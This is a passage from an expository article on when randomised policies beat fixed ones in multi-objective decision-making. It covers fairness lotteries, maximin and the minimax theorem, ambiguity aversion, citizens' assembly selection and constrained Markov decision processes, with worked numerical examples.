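| Indirect | Direct | 90% | 19.9 |
| Direct | Indirect | 90% | 14.5 |
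| Teleport | Indirect | 85% | 8.5 |
| Teleport | Teleport | 72.25% | 0 |
| Teleport with probability 0.65, otherwise indirect | Indirect | 90.25% | 13.2 |

The best fixed policy is to go out by the direct route and come back by the indirect one. The lottery in the last row is safer and quicker on average. Its chance of success is $0.65\times0.85+0.35\times1=0.9025$, and its expected time is $0.65\times8.5+0.35\times22=13.225$.

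Choosing the indirect route with a probability only slightly above 0.2 would suit the stated aim even better. The chance of success is then above 88 per cent, and the expected time is just over 11.2. No probability is exactly optimal, because the chance of success must be strictly above 88 per cent, and any probability that achieves this could be lowered slightly and still achieve it.

Rodriguez-Soto shows that the same thing can happen with A and B. Suppose the score is half the first expected result plus the second, with a bonus of 1 if the first is above zero. "Always A" scores 1.5 and "always B" scores 1, while a lottery that picks A with a small probability $p$ and B otherwise scores $2-p/2$. The score rises as $p$ shrinks, but the bonus disappears when $p$ reaches zero, so no policy is optimal. This cannot happen if the aggregation function is continuous.

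If the objectives had to be balanced in every run, the spaceship would have to take the indirect route on both legs, because each mission either succeeds or fails and only that choice always succeeds. The expected time would then be 22. Vamplew and colleagues consider this clearly inappropriate, since the user in their example accepts some failures in return for speed. They also warn that people may prefer the more consistent results of a deterministic policy to a lottery between such different ones. Similarly, Hayes and colleagues say that patients would probably object to a random choice of drugs.

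Vamplew and colleagues were mainly interested in learning algorithms that choose each step separately. At the distant planet, such an algorithm rejects the teleporter, which succeeds only 85 per cent of the time. It chooses the direct route over the indirect one because the direct route is faster and succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The mission's overall chance of success then stays above 88 per cent only if the outward leg is indirect. The algorithm therefore goes out by the indirect route and returns by the direct one. This takes 5.4 units longer than the reverse order and is no safer.

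A captain following the best fixed plan would face the same temptation. After flying out safely by the direct route, the captain can return indirectly, which takes 10 units of time, or directly, which takes 7.9 on average and seems safe enough. But if the captain always switches to the direct return, only 81 per cent of missions will succeed. To keep to the plan, the captain has to count the danger of the outward leg even though it has passed.

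### Does the loser deserve another toss?

Economists and philosophers have a similar dispute about how to share things fairly between people. They distinguish judging a lottery ex ante, by each person's prospects before it is held, from judging it ex post, by what each person ends up with. The dispute centres on the independence axiom, a standard axiom of expected utility theory.

Suppose prospect $L$ is at least as good as prospect $M$. According to the independence axiom, a lottery that gives $L$ with some probability and a third prospect $N$ otherwise is at least as good as one that gives $M$ with the same probability and $N$ otherwise. Balancing the objectives in every run satisfies this axiom, because $\mathbb{E}[f(G)]$ is linear in the probabilities.

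Balancing the objectives on average can violate the independence axiom, which implies that a coin toss between two equally good options is no better than either of them. If the score is the product of the objectives' average values, the toss between A and B scores higher than either option alone.

In 1955, John Harsanyi argued for adding up people's interests. He assumed that each person's preferences and society's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. He proved that society must then rank prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Under such a ranking, a lottery is never better than the best of its possible outcomes, so anyone who thinks it can be has to reject one of his assumptions.

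In 1967, Peter Diamond was willing to accept the independence axiom for an individual's own choices but rejected it for society's. In his example, two people have equal claims to an indivisible good, so the only possible results are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Under an equally weighted sum, giving the good to the first person scores the same as tossing a fair coin for it. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives the second person a chance, and he thought society should care about how it reaches a result as well as the result itself.

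*On the normative status of mixed strategies* (Zollman, 2020) describes two everyday cases: a parent who can attend either his daughter's softball game or his son's concert, and a homeless shelter with more people than beds. When nothing distinguishes the claims, a lottery gives everyone an equal chance, which no fixed choice can do. But their chances are equal only until the lots are drawn.

Mark Machina illustrated the resulting difficulty in 1989 with the example of a mother who has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either of them outright. The daughter wins the toss, and the son asks for another. He argues that his mother can now either give the treat to his sister or toss a coin, and that she has just shown she prefers to toss a coin.

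If she agrees, whoever loses the next toss can make the same argument, and she may never hand over the treat. Requiring balance in every run avoids this because she then has no reason to toss again, but she would also have had no reason to toss the first time.

The problem extends beyond sharing. Zollman points out that anyone who strictly prefers a lottery to one of its possible results will feel worse off if they see that result come up. They would rather not know the result, or would like to run the lottery again. People who maximise expected utility randomise only between options they find equally good, so they never have this reason to regret the result or avoid learning it.

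### The toss as part of the outcome

One reply is that the son has misdescribed the options. Giving the treat to his sister after a fair toss is a different outcome from giving it to her outright, because only the outright gift treats him unfairly. John Broome has defended a view of this kind. He holds that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. When two people have equal claims to an indivisible good, a fair lottery can't satisfy both, but it can give each an equal chance.

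We can include the fairness of the toss in the every-run criterion. Suppose a run scores 1 when either child gets the treat, plus a bonus $b$ if the mother chose the winner by a fair toss. Giving the treat outright scores 1 and tossing for it scores $1+b$, whichever child wins. The mother should therefore toss the coin once, and she has no reason to toss it again because the first toss has already earned the bonus.

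A coin toss can have lasting effects for other reasons. Zollman imagines a judgemental acquaintance who offers a guest two cookies, one larger than the other. The acquaintance will think the guest greedy for taking the large one and falsely modest for taking the small one, but he approves of tossing a coin. The guest gains his approval however the coin lands, and is happy to find out the result.

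This reply preserves independence but changes what the lottery does. Zollman observes that if the toss is part of the outcome, the coin no longer mixes the original options but leads to new outcomes. The bonus also has to depend on the odds as well as on who gets the treat, because a lottery with odds of 99 to 1 in the daughter's favour would hardly be fair to the son. The mother therefore has to know the odds before she can score the result.

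Without limits on how people may redescribe outcomes, this reply would let them explain away any violation of independence, and the axiom would rule nothing out. Broome answers that two outcomes count as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The dispute is then about whether unfairness is such a difference. Unfairness more plausibly counts as one when a child has lost a treat than when a planner has neglected one of its own objectives.

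### Keeping to the plan

Machina's mother answers more simply that her son has already had his chance. She compares whole plans as they stood before the toss, and she preferred to toss once and accept the result. The son's argument works only if she ignores the risk both children took in the toss. Machina argued that someone whose preferences violate independence shouldn't be expected to ignore such risks, and can therefore act consistently over time.

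The mother might make it harder to change her mind by asking a neighbour to toss the coin and hand over the treat. This would ensure that she follows the plan, but it wouldn't explain why a chance that no longer exists should matter to a child who still wants the treat. A defender of the mother could answer that a second toss would give the daughter an even chance of losing a treat she won fairly.

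Zollman concludes that it is hard to make sense of a strict preference for randomising without accepting some difficult consequences. Fairness cases are among the more persuasive examples of such a preference, because a person can have a claim to a chance. Hayes and colleagues warn that "objectives are not agents" and criticise attempts to settle conflicts between one person's objectives by voting or by treating the objectives as players in a game. They make an exception for a decision-maker who cares about other people and treats each person's interests as an objective.

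The fairness argument for lotteries applies only when the objectives stand for people. A patient left off a waiting list, for example, can complain of never having had a chance. For other objectives, such as a reservoir's electricity output, the best reason for balance on average is that results accumulate over many runs.

### A plan that changes after the first step

The conflict between earlier and later evaluations can arise without a coin toss, as Rodriguez-Soto shows with a two-step problem. At the first step, the decision-maker has no choice and receives (1, 0). At the second, the options are P, which adds (2, 20), and Q, which adds (3, 1).

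The aggregation function is a Chebyshev function, which scores a result as minus its largest weighted distance from a target, so higher scores are better. The target is (3.5, 20), and the weights are 1 and 1/19. P leads to a total of (3, 20), which is 0.5 below the target on the first objective and matches it on the second, so it scores −0.5. This table gives the scores from the start and from the second step; the second-step scores leave out the reward already received.

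| Choice at the second step | Score from the start | Score from the second step |
|---|---|---|
| P | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Q | −1 | −1 |
| P with probability 3/4 | −0.25 | −1.25 |
| P with probability 1/4 | −0.75 | −0.75 |

P is the better fixed choice when judged from the start, but Q is better when judged from the second step. The optimal probability of choosing P also falls from 3/4 to 1/4. Rodriguez-Soto calls such policies contradictory because they look optimal at first and then seem to require a mistake.

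The same problem arises with a smoother function. Rodriguez-Soto gives another score for the same two steps, $\sqrt{x^2+1}+y/20$, which always rises when either result improves. Q scores higher from the start (4.17 against 4.16), but P scores higher from the second step (3.24 against 3.21). Lotteries don't help here, so no policy is best from both points. A weighted sum avoids the conflict because the earlier reward adds the same amount to every option's score.

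In these examples, the decision-maker can remove the conflict by remembering the (1, 0) and including it in the calculation at the second step. The totals and scores are then the same as they were at the start.

When the objectives are balanced in every run, remembering past rewards is always enough. The expected score from the start is the average of the expected scores after each possible history, weighted by each history's probability. If a different continuation were better after one of those histories, switching to it there would also raise the expected score from the start, so the original plan wouldn't have been optimal.

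Balancing on average offers no such guarantee. Suppose the decision-maker follows the best lottery from the start, which picks P with probability 3/4, and it draws Q. Even with the (1, 0) included, going ahead with Q now scores −1, switching to P scores −0.5, and drawing again with the same odds scores −0.25. The decision-maker is in the position of Machina's mother. To keep to the plan, it has to count the 3/4 chance of P that it has just lost, as well as everything it has received.

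Most planning algorithms for several objectives evaluate a policy only from the initial state, so they can produce contradictory policies without detecting the conflict. Rodriguez-Soto recommends checking whether a policy is also optimal from later states. For a randomised policy, that check should include the moment just after the draw, when the decision-maker knows the result but hasn't yet acted on it.

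## What if only the worst-served objective counts, or nobody knows which will count?

The maximin rule scores each policy by its expected result on the worst-served objective and picks the policy with the highest score. Often only a randomised policy can reach that score. The rule suits a decision-maker who expects a single objective to count in the end but has no idea which one.

Suppose option A scores (4, 0) on two objectives and option B scores (0, 1), so the lower score is 0 under either option. A policy that picks A with probability $p$ and B otherwise has expected scores of $4p$ and $1-p$. The first rises with $p$ and the second falls, so the lower of the two is largest when they are equal, which happens at $p=1/5$, where both are 0.8.

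The product rule would give A a probability of one half, with expected results of (2, 0.5). Maximin yields 1.2 less on the first objective than the product rule does, and 0.3 more on the second. Whether this is a good trade depends on how a point on one objective compares with a point on the other. If we measured the first objective in units four times as large, A would score (1, 0) and maximin would also give A a probability of one half. Maximin therefore requires the objectives to be on a common scale, while the product rule does not.

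### An opponent who picks the objective

Maximin can be treated as a game. The decision-maker announces the odds of a lottery. An opponent, who knows the odds but not what was drawn, then picks the objective that will count, either directly or by drawing lots, and tries to make the result as low as possible.

Let $v_i(k)$ be what option $k$ yields on objective $i$, let $p_k$ be the decision-maker's odds and let $w_i$ be the opponent's. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that, with finitely many options and objectives,

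$$\max_p \min_i \sum_k p_k v_i(k) = \min_w \max_k \sum_i w_i v_i(k).$$

This is the minimax theorem. On the left, the decision-maker announces odds and the opponent responds with the objective those odds serve worst. On the right, the opponent announces odds and the decision-maker responds with the best option. The two sides are equal, so neither player loses by announcing their odds first.

The opponent's odds act as weights on the objectives. If the opponent picks the first objective with probability $w$, A is worth $4w$ and B is worth $1-w$. The opponent wants the larger of these to be as small as possible, so it chooses $w=1/5$, which makes both options worth 0.8. The decision-maker can't do better than 0.8, because every lottery between A and B has a weighted sum of 0.8 under the weights 1/5 and 4/5, and the lower of two results can't exceed their weighted average.

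The general proof uses a separating line, like the proof of the fungibility theorem. Let $t$ be the highest maximin score that any lottery reaches. The line runs between the achievable set and the region where every result exceeds $t$. Its slope gives weights under which no policy has a weighted sum above $t$, so an opponent who uses those weights can keep the decision-maker from getting more than $t$. Without lotteries, the equality can fail. A decision-maker who must choose A or B can guarantee only 0, but an opponent who has to announce odds first still can't push the result below 0.8.

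As before, the weights don't identify the lottery, and they change with the options. If A improved to (9, 0), the opponent's probabilities would change to 1/10 and 9/10. Someone who uses maximin therefore acts as if the first objective had become less likely to count, when it has only become easier to serve.

### If the opponent sees the draw

The guarantee of 0.8 holds only if the opponent chooses without knowing the result of the draw. An opponent who knows it can pick the second objective after A and the first after B, so the decision-maker always gets 0. The value of the same lottery therefore falls from $\min_i \mathbb{E}[G_i]$ to $\mathbb{E}[\min_i G_i]$. The second formula is balance in every run with the minimum as the aggregation function, and under it no lottery over fixed policies can do better than the best of those policies.

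The simplest way to secure the guarantee is to fix the objective before anyone sees the result of the draw. It works equally well to hold the draw earlier and keep the result sealed until the objective is fixed.

Suppose the decision-maker could also choose a compromise, C, which yields 0.5 on both objectives whatever the opponent knows. If the opponent sees the draw with probability $s$, the lottery between A and B is worth $0.8(1-s)$, so C is the better choice once $s$ exceeds 3/8.

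### Raiffa's coin

People can want this kind of protection even when nobody is working against them. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described choices in which many people avoid bets with unknown odds, a tendency now called ambiguity aversion. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang tested a version of his puzzle in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2023). One urn holds 49 white balls and 51 red ones. Another holds 100 balls that are green or yellow in unknown proportions. The experimenter draws a ball from each urn, and the subject can bet on white, green or yellow.

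A bet on white has a 49 per cent chance of winning. Someone who would rather bet on white than on yellow must think yellow is at most 49 per cent likely. Green is then at least 51 per cent likely, so they should bet on green, but many people still bet on white.

Howard Raiffa replied to Ellsberg in the same year, arguing that a person could toss a fair coin and bet on green if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. The chance of winning is then 50 per cent, whatever the urn contains. *Randomize at your own Risk* describes this as reducing uncertainty to risk, that is, replacing unknown odds with known ones.

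Raiffa's argument has the same geometry as the earlier choice among A, B and C, with the two possible colours of the ball as the objectives. A bet on green scores (1, 0), a bet on yellow scores (0, 1), and a bet on white scores (0.49, 0.49), just below the line between the other two.

Kuzmics and colleagues consider why someone might still bet on white. They may not think of tossing a coin, may not follow the argument for it, or may have no coin. They may also be unable to commit to the result. Once the coin lands heads, they hold a bet on green with unknown odds, which they wanted to avoid, so they will want to toss again. They are then in the position of Machina's mother, and may end up betting on white.

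In some sessions, the experimenters offered the coin as a fourth option. After the experimenter had drawn the balls, somebody else tossed the coin and the experimenter placed the bet, so the subject could not reconsider. Some subjects also watched two short videos before choosing. One showed how to calculate the chance of winning for each colour of ball, and the other explained that the chance is unknown once the coin has landed. Subjects without the coin option were told that they could imagine a toss.

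| Session | Bet on white | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|
| No coin option, no videos | 45% | not offered |
| No coin option, both videos | 58% | not offered |
| Coin option, no videos | 37% | 26% |
| Coin option, both videos | 23% | 55% |

Kuzmics and colleagues infer that up to 35 per cent of people would like somebody to provide a lottery, because they can't create one and commit to it themselves. The evidence is suggestive. Each group had only 54 to 60 subjects, and the rise from 45 to 58 per cent could be due to chance. When subjects without the coin option saw only the video that supports Raiffa's argument, the share who bet on white fell to 27 per cent. The difference between 58 and 23 per cent is too large to attribute to chance, but the researchers decided to test it only after seeing the data.

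### Choosing a project when the odds are unknown

The same reasoning applies to business decisions. *“Dice”-sion making under uncertainty* (Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2016) describes a manager who must choose one of five projects, each of which will have either a low or a high value. The manager's best estimate is that both are equally likely, but the true odds may be worse, especially for projects with a high expected value. The total error is limited, so if the estimate for one project is as wrong as it can be, the estimates for the other four are correct.

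The manager wants the highest expected value under the worst possible odds. The table's values are in millions of dollars. The worst cases for the single projects follow from the paper's formula.

| Choice | Low value | High value | Expected value at even odds | Expected value at the worst odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project 1 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Project 2 | 0.04 | 1.79 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
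| Project 3 | −0.05 | 3.50 | 1.73 | −0.05 |
| Project 4 | −0.10 | 5.39 | 2.65 | −0.10 |
| Project 5 | −0.51 | 6.62 | 3.06 | −0.51 |
| Best lottery | | | 2.31 | 1.48 |

The best lottery picks projects 3, 4 and 5 with probabilities of 47, 30 and 23 per cent. Any one of these projects could be certain to turn out badly, but then the other two still have even odds. Whichever it is, the lottery's expected value falls by only about 0.8. (The paper names project 5 as the best fixed choice, with a worst case of 0.50. According to its own formula, that figure belongs to project 1.)

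Delage and colleagues prove that for any measure of risk that penalises unknown odds and meets a mild continuity condition, there is a decision problem in which a lottery beats every fixed choice. Their proof uses an urn with balls of $K$ colours in unknown proportions. A player names a colour, then loses a dollar if a ball drawn from the urn has that colour and wins a dollar otherwise. For any fixed colour, the worst case is a certain loss, because every ball might have that colour. A player who names a colour at random, with equal odds, loses with probability $1/K$ whatever the urn contains. If $K$ is large enough, the random choice is better under any measure covered by the theorem.

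That result depends on the odds being unknown. When the odds are known, randomising has no benefit under most common measures of risk, although it does under a few.

The manager also has to keep to the plan. Once the lottery has been drawn, the chosen project has a worst case below zero, and the manager could switch to project 1 and be sure of an expected value of about 0.50. Delage and colleagues discuss the same temptation in a related example, and suggest that the manager could let a third party carry out the decision, sign a contract with a penalty for changing course, or announce the plan in public. They accept that some people would rather reject any criterion that creates this temptation. But many people use such criteria routinely, and those who never consider a lottery may be getting a worse result than they need to.

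### Armstrong's robot

Maximin does not use probabilities for the objectives. A Bayesian decision-maker, who assigns a probability to everything uncertain, can average over the objectives instead. This gives each policy a single score, so some fixed policy is always as good as any lottery.

In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Stuart Armstrong illustrates this with a robot that can move one square to the left or right on each turn. One possible reward function gives a reward of 1 for each turn on the left square, and the other does the same for the right square. The robot assigns probability 0.501 to the first being correct and 0.499 to the second, and it can't learn any more about which is right. Its best policy is to go left and stay there forever.

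This looks like a case of Goodhart's law, according to which a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimises for it. A difference of 0.2 percentage points has made the second reward function irrelevant. But Armstrong argues that the policy is reasonable even for someone who cares only about the right square, if that person doesn't yet know which reward function the robot will find more probable. If each is equally likely to come out ahead, a robot that commits to the more probable one has a one-half chance of spending every turn on the right square. A robot that keeps moving between the two squares wastes turns in the middle, and spends only a quarter of its time on the right square if it never pauses. Before the probabilities are known, that person should therefore prefer the robot that commits.

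Tossing a fair coin at the start would also give each square an even chance. By the robot's own probabilities, this earns 0.5 per turn on average, compared with 0.501 for going left, so a robot that doubted its probabilities would lose little by tossing the coin as a precaution. If the robot were 90 per cent sure about the left square, it would expect to lose 0.4 per turn by tossing the coin.

Armstrong then changes the rewards to have diminishing returns. After $n$ turns on a square, the next turn there gives a reward of $1/(1+\log n)$, and the robot discounts future rewards. Unless the robot is certain which square counts, it now does best to return to both squares infinitely often. For example, a robot that is 90 per cent sure that the left square is the one that counts, and has already spent 3,000 turns there, expects slightly less than 0.1 from another turn on the left. It expects 0.1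 from a first turn on the right once it gets there.

The robot can achieve this balance without a lottery by following a fixed timetable. Armstrong thinks we fear Goodhart's law partly because we know that our values have diminishing returns (twice as much friendship wouldn't make up for a world with no fun) but tend to reason about them with linear rewards.

Even with linear rewards, the best policy can be balanced if a compromise is available. Suppose there is also a square that gives a reward of 0.7 under the first reward function and 0.5 under the second. Its expected reward is about 0.60 per turn, so the robot should go there and stay. But if another square gives 1.5 under the first function and −0.1 under the second, the robot should choose that one, for an expected reward of about 0.70, even though it would score higher under the second function by doing nothing.

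### Averaging or the minimum?

Armstrong has also argued that averaging is usually better than maximising the minimum. Suppose that only one of 1,024 conditions is essential to a good outcome, and nobody knows which. A decision-maker who averages will let one condition fail if the gain is worth a 1-in-1,024 risk of losing everything. One who maximises the minimum treats every condition as essential, so they will refuse however large the gain. If a condition has already failed, they will give up almost any amount of other value for a tiny chance of repairing it.

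Armstrong also argues, more generally, that anyone who favours the minimum needs a reason to think it works better. They could then build that reason into the average, for example by giving more weight to a disaster they had overlooked. He says he hasn't fully proved this, and he grants that the minimum might be safer in practice if people are bad at estimating their own trade-offs.

By the minimax theorem, maximin also maximises a weighted average, but with weights that an imaginary opponent chooses to be as damaging as possible. Someone who has good evidence about which objective will count has little reason to replace that evidence with an opponent's weights. This argument is weaker when, as with Ellsberg's urn, there is no evidence for estimating the odds. Averaging is also hard to defend if a real opponent will choose the objective after studying the policy.

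### Lotteries for citizens' assemblies

Some organisations use a refined version of maximin to choose the members of citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people meet to discuss a policy question. The organisers invite thousands of people at random, then draw a panel from the pool of those who accept. The panel has to meet quotas for characteristics such as age, gender and education, because some groups are much more likely to volunteer than others.

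Each volunteer's chance of a place on the panel can serve as an objective. Any fixed panel gives its members a chance of 1 and everyone else a chance of 0, so only a lottery over panels can give everyone some chance. The objectives are all probabilities of getting a place, so they are already on a common scale.

The quotas usually make equal chances impossible. Suppose 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates volunteer for a panel of ten, which must include five of each. Graduates then have an average chance of selection of 6.25 per cent, and non-graduates 25 per cent. A lottery does best for the worst-off volunteer by giving every graduate the same 6.25 per cent chance.

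In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) developed Leximin, an algorithm for this problem. It makes the lowest chance as high as possible, then the second-lowest, and so on. Leximin therefore ranks chances of (0.1, 0.3) above (0.1, 0.1), while under plain maximin the two are tied.

There are usually far too many valid panels to list, but the fairest lottery needs only a few of them, so the algorithm builds up a small collection. It finds the fairest odds for the panels it has, adds the panel expected to improve fairness most, and repeats until no other panel would help.

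Flanigan and colleagues compared Leximin with an older algorithm, Legacy, on data from ten real assemblies in Europe and North America. Legacy picks people one at a time and tries to avoid breaking a quota later. The table shows five of the ten. Legacy's figures are upper limits, estimated with 99 per cent confidence from repeated draws.

| Pool | Panel | Chance if all were equal | Lowest chance under Legacy | Lowest chance under Leximin |
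|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% |
| 321 | 30 | 9.3% | at most 0.03% | 4.7% |
| 161 | 44 | 27.3% | at most 0.15% | 8.6% |
| 342 | 170 | 49.7% | at most 2.24% | 32.5% |
| 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% |

Across the ten assemblies, the lowest chance under Leximin was between 26 and 65 per cent of an equal share. In the median assembly, Legacy gave 46 per cent of the pool a smaller chance than Leximin gave anyone. Leximin also produced a higher geometric mean of the chances than Legacy in every assembly, although it wasn't designed to maximise that. By June 2021, the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits assemblies, had used Leximin to select more than 40 panels.

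This design uses both kinds of balance. Every panel has to meet the quotas, because a lottery over panels that were representative only on average could produce a panel made up entirely of graduates. Each volunteer has a chance of serving before the draw, and the lottery can spread those chances more evenly.

Making the highest chance as low as possible is a reasonable alternative to raising the lowest. According to *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024), it is the best protection against volunteers who might lie about themselves to join a group with better odds.

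Each volunteer's chance of selection also doesn't determine the lottery. Suppose four people volunteer for two places. A fair coin toss between the pair 1 and 2 and the pair 3 and 4 gives everyone an even chance, as does a uniform draw from all six possible pairs. But with the coin toss, persons 1 and 3 can never serve together. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026) report in *Maximally Random Sortition* that Leximin and similar algorithms have this weakness because they use only a few of the possible panels.

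Their alternative gives every valid panel an equal chance of being drawn. Listing all the panels is impractical, but their algorithm made such a draw in 78 of 86 real selection problems and failed only where there were unusually many quotas. The volunteers' chances of selection are fairer than under Legacy but less fair than under Leximin. A second version starts with fixed chances for each volunteer, such as those from Leximin, and makes the choice of panel as random as those chances allow.

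### Majority cycles in language-model training

Developers of language models often train them on human judgements about which of two answers is better. A common method gives each answer a single score, chosen to predict those judgements, and trains the model to produce answers with high scores. This can go wrong when people disagree, because majorities can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and no set of scores can represent such a cycle.

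Suppose 40 per cent of people rank the answers X, Y, Z, 35 per cent rank them Y, Z, X, and 25 per cent rank them Z, X, Y. Then 65 per cent prefer X to Y, 75 per cent prefer Y to Z, and 60 per cent prefer Z to X. If the training data contain every comparison equally often, the standard scoring method ranks answers by their average share of the votes. Y comes first, although 65 per cent of people prefer X to Y.

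In 2023, Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which instead trains the model to give answers that people prefer, on average, to those of any competing policy. For a small set of answers, this is a maximin problem in which the objectives are the policy's vote shares against each possible rival. Here is how the three answers compare with a lottery that picks X, Y and Z with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3.

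| Policy | Share against X | Share against Y | Share against Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always X | 50% | 65% | 40% |
| Always Y | 35% | 50% | 75% |
| Always Z | 60% | 25% | 50% |
| Lottery | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An answer compared with itself gets half the votes. Unlike every fixed answer, the lottery does not lose to any rival. Voting theorists call it a maximal lottery and have studied such lotteries since the 1960s.

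Liu and colleagues proved in 2025 that scores can represent the majority's preferences only if those preferences contain no cycle. They also proved that Nash learning leads to a lottery exactly when no single answer beats every other by a majority. In their model of random preferences, cycles become very likely as the number of answers grows, and so does the lack of an overall winner. Real people may agree more often than Liu's model assumes. Developers usually penalise a language model for straying too far from its starting behaviour, which preserves some randomness even when one answer is the clear favourite.

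The lottery's guarantee again depends on when the rival answer is chosen. A user sees only one answer, and whichever it is, a majority would have preferred another. If a critic can read the answer before proposing an alternative, the lottery gets 34.5 per cent of the votes on average, whereas "always X" would get 40 per cent.

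## How much randomness is needed, and can a fixed rule replace it?

In a problem with two objectives and finitely many states and actions, choosing at random between two deterministic policies is enough to reach any Pareto-optimal result. Each further objective requires at most one more policy. A fixed rule can sometimes replace the random choice, either by following a timetable or by selecting a policy based on an irrelevant detail of the situation.

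### Why a few policies are enough

With two objectives, the achievable set of such a problem is a polygon whose corners are the value vectors of deterministic policies. Any point in a polygon lies in a triangle formed by three of its corners, so a lottery over the corresponding three policies can reach it. Carathéodory's theorem extends this to $d$ objectives, where a lottery over at most $d+1$ deterministic policies can produce any achievable value vector.

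With $d$ objectives, a decision-maker can achieve any Pareto-optimal result by randomising among at most $d$ deterministic policies. With two objectives, the achievable results form a polygon whose corners are deterministic policies. A point in the interior isn't Pareto-optimal, because a small step up and to the right improves both results. The Pareto-optimal points therefore lie on edges, and every point on an edge is a weighted average of its two ends. With three objectives, they lie on the flat faces of a solid, and every point on a face is a weighted average of at most three of its corners.

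Luo and Pappas apply this to any aggregation function whose score strictly rises when one result improves and the others stay the same. Whatever the function's shape, if a best policy exists, some mixture of at most $d$ deterministic policies is best. Fewer are not always enough. With $n$ exclusive targets, for example, a lottery that leaves one out scores zero under the product, so the best lottery must include $n$ policies.

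The limit of $d+1$ also holds when the set of expected value vectors is not a polygon. Main and Randour prove that $d+1$ policies are enough to match any expected value vector exactly whenever every policy has a finite expected result on each objective. If some expected results are infinite but still well defined, as with the journey time of a commuter who may never arrive, $d+1$ policies can come arbitrarily close to an expected value vector but may not reach it. For many standard objectives, the policies at the corners need only finite memory, so a controller can store at most $d+1$ of them and choose one at the start.

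### Caps and extra actions

Many decision-makers maximise one quantity while keeping $K$ others under a cap. That makes $K+1$ objectives, so a mixture of $K+1$ deterministic policies is enough.

We can also count the actions used by a policy that randomises as it runs. A deterministic policy without memory uses one action in each state. Ross (1989), in *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints*, proved that $K$ caps on long-run averages require at most $K$ extra actions, counted over all states together, so the decision-maker never has to randomise in more than $K$ states. With one cap and a thousand states, for example, it is enough to randomise between two actions in a single state. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained discounted dynamic programming*, proved the same limit on extra actions for discounted rewards, even with infinitely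 many states.

Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum add, in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, that the $K+1$ deterministic policies can be ordered so that each differs from the next in only one state. They also give an example in which fewer than $K+1$ policies are enough. Suppose a bus starts at one of two depots, with equal odds, and stays there for good. At either depot, the driver tosses a coin every morning to choose between two routes. This policy has two extra actions, one at each depot, so the general result allows for three deterministic policies. But the driver could get the same expected results from just two by tossing the coin once, before the first morning, and taking the first route every day after heads or the second every day after tails, whichever the depot.

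### Finding the odds with a linear programme

The standard way to compute the best policy under caps is to work out how often each action should be taken in each state, then derive the policy from those frequencies. In the earlier bus company example, suppose a sound engine becomes worn overnight with probability 1/4. When the engine is worn, the company can service it, which takes the bus off the road for a day and makes the engine sound again. If the company runs the bus instead, the engine breaks down with probability 1/6, and a new one is in place by the next morning. The company wants the bus on the road as often as possible, with at most one breakdown every 20 days on average.

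The unknowns are three long-run frequencies: the share of days on which the engine is sound ($x_1$), the share on which it is worn and the company services it ($x_2$), and the share on which it is worn and the company runs the bus ($x_3$). They must satisfy

$$x_1+x_2+x_3=1,$$
$$\tfrac14x_1 = x_2+\tfrac16x_3.$$

The second equation holds because, in the long run, the engine must become worn as often as it stops being worn. The bus is on the road for a share $x_1+x_3$ of days, and breakdowns occur on a share $x_3/6$. The company therefore maximises $x_1+x_3$ subject to the two equations and $x_3/6\le0.05$, with no frequency below zero. The objective and constraints are linear, so standard software can solve even very large versions quickly.

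The two equations give $x_2 = 0.2-x_3/3$. Running a worn engine more often reduces the days lost to servicing, so the company should do so up to the cap, $x_3=0.3$. Then $x_2=0.1$ and $x_1=0.6$, and the bus is on the road on 90 per cent of days.

The probability of taking an action in a state is the frequency with which they occur together, divided by the frequency of the state. If the engine is worn on 40 per cent of days and the company services a worn engine on 10 per cent of all days, the policy is to service a worn engine with probability 0.1/0.4, or one time in four. If a state never occurs, the choice of action there doesn't matter. Luo and Pappas prove that some policy without memory can reproduce the long-run frequencies of any policy, even one that uses the whole history, so searching over frequencies can't miss a better result.

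The limit on extra actions also follows from the linear programme. A linear programme with a solution always has one at a corner of the region its constraints allow, and at a corner the number of positive unknowns is at most the number of independent constraints. A problem with $n$ states has $n$ independent equations, because one of the balance equations follows from the others. With $K$ caps added, at most $n+K$ frequencies are positive at a corner. If every state occurs, each needs at least one action with a positive frequency, leaving at most $K$ extra actions. The bus company has two states and one cap, and all three of its frequencies are positive. Without the cap, two positive frequencies would be enough, and the policy would be deterministic.

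The programme is nearly the same for discounted rewards. Its unknowns are the expected discounted number of times the decision-maker takes each action in each state, and its balance equations include the probability of starting in each state.

### One draw or many

As before, a single fair coin toss between the servicing policy and the running policy gives the same averages as servicing a worn engine one time in four. Luo and Pappas give the conversion for any two neighbouring policies, meaning policies that differ in one state. Let $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ be the frequencies of that state under the two policies. If a single draw would pick the first policy with probability $b$, then repeated draws should choose its action with probability

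$$\alpha = \frac{b\,\nu_1}{b\,\nu_1+(1-b)\,\nu_2}.$$

The bus company's engine is worn on 20 per cent of days under one policy and 60 per cent under the other. If a fair coin chooses between the two policies at the start, the equivalent policy that randomises each day takes the first policy's action on a worn engine with probability $0.1/(0.1+0.3)$, or one in four. Denardo and colleagues give a formula for converting random actions back into a random choice of policy when rewards are discounted. It divides each action's probability by how often the state would occur if the decision-maker always took that action there, then rescales the results to add up to one.

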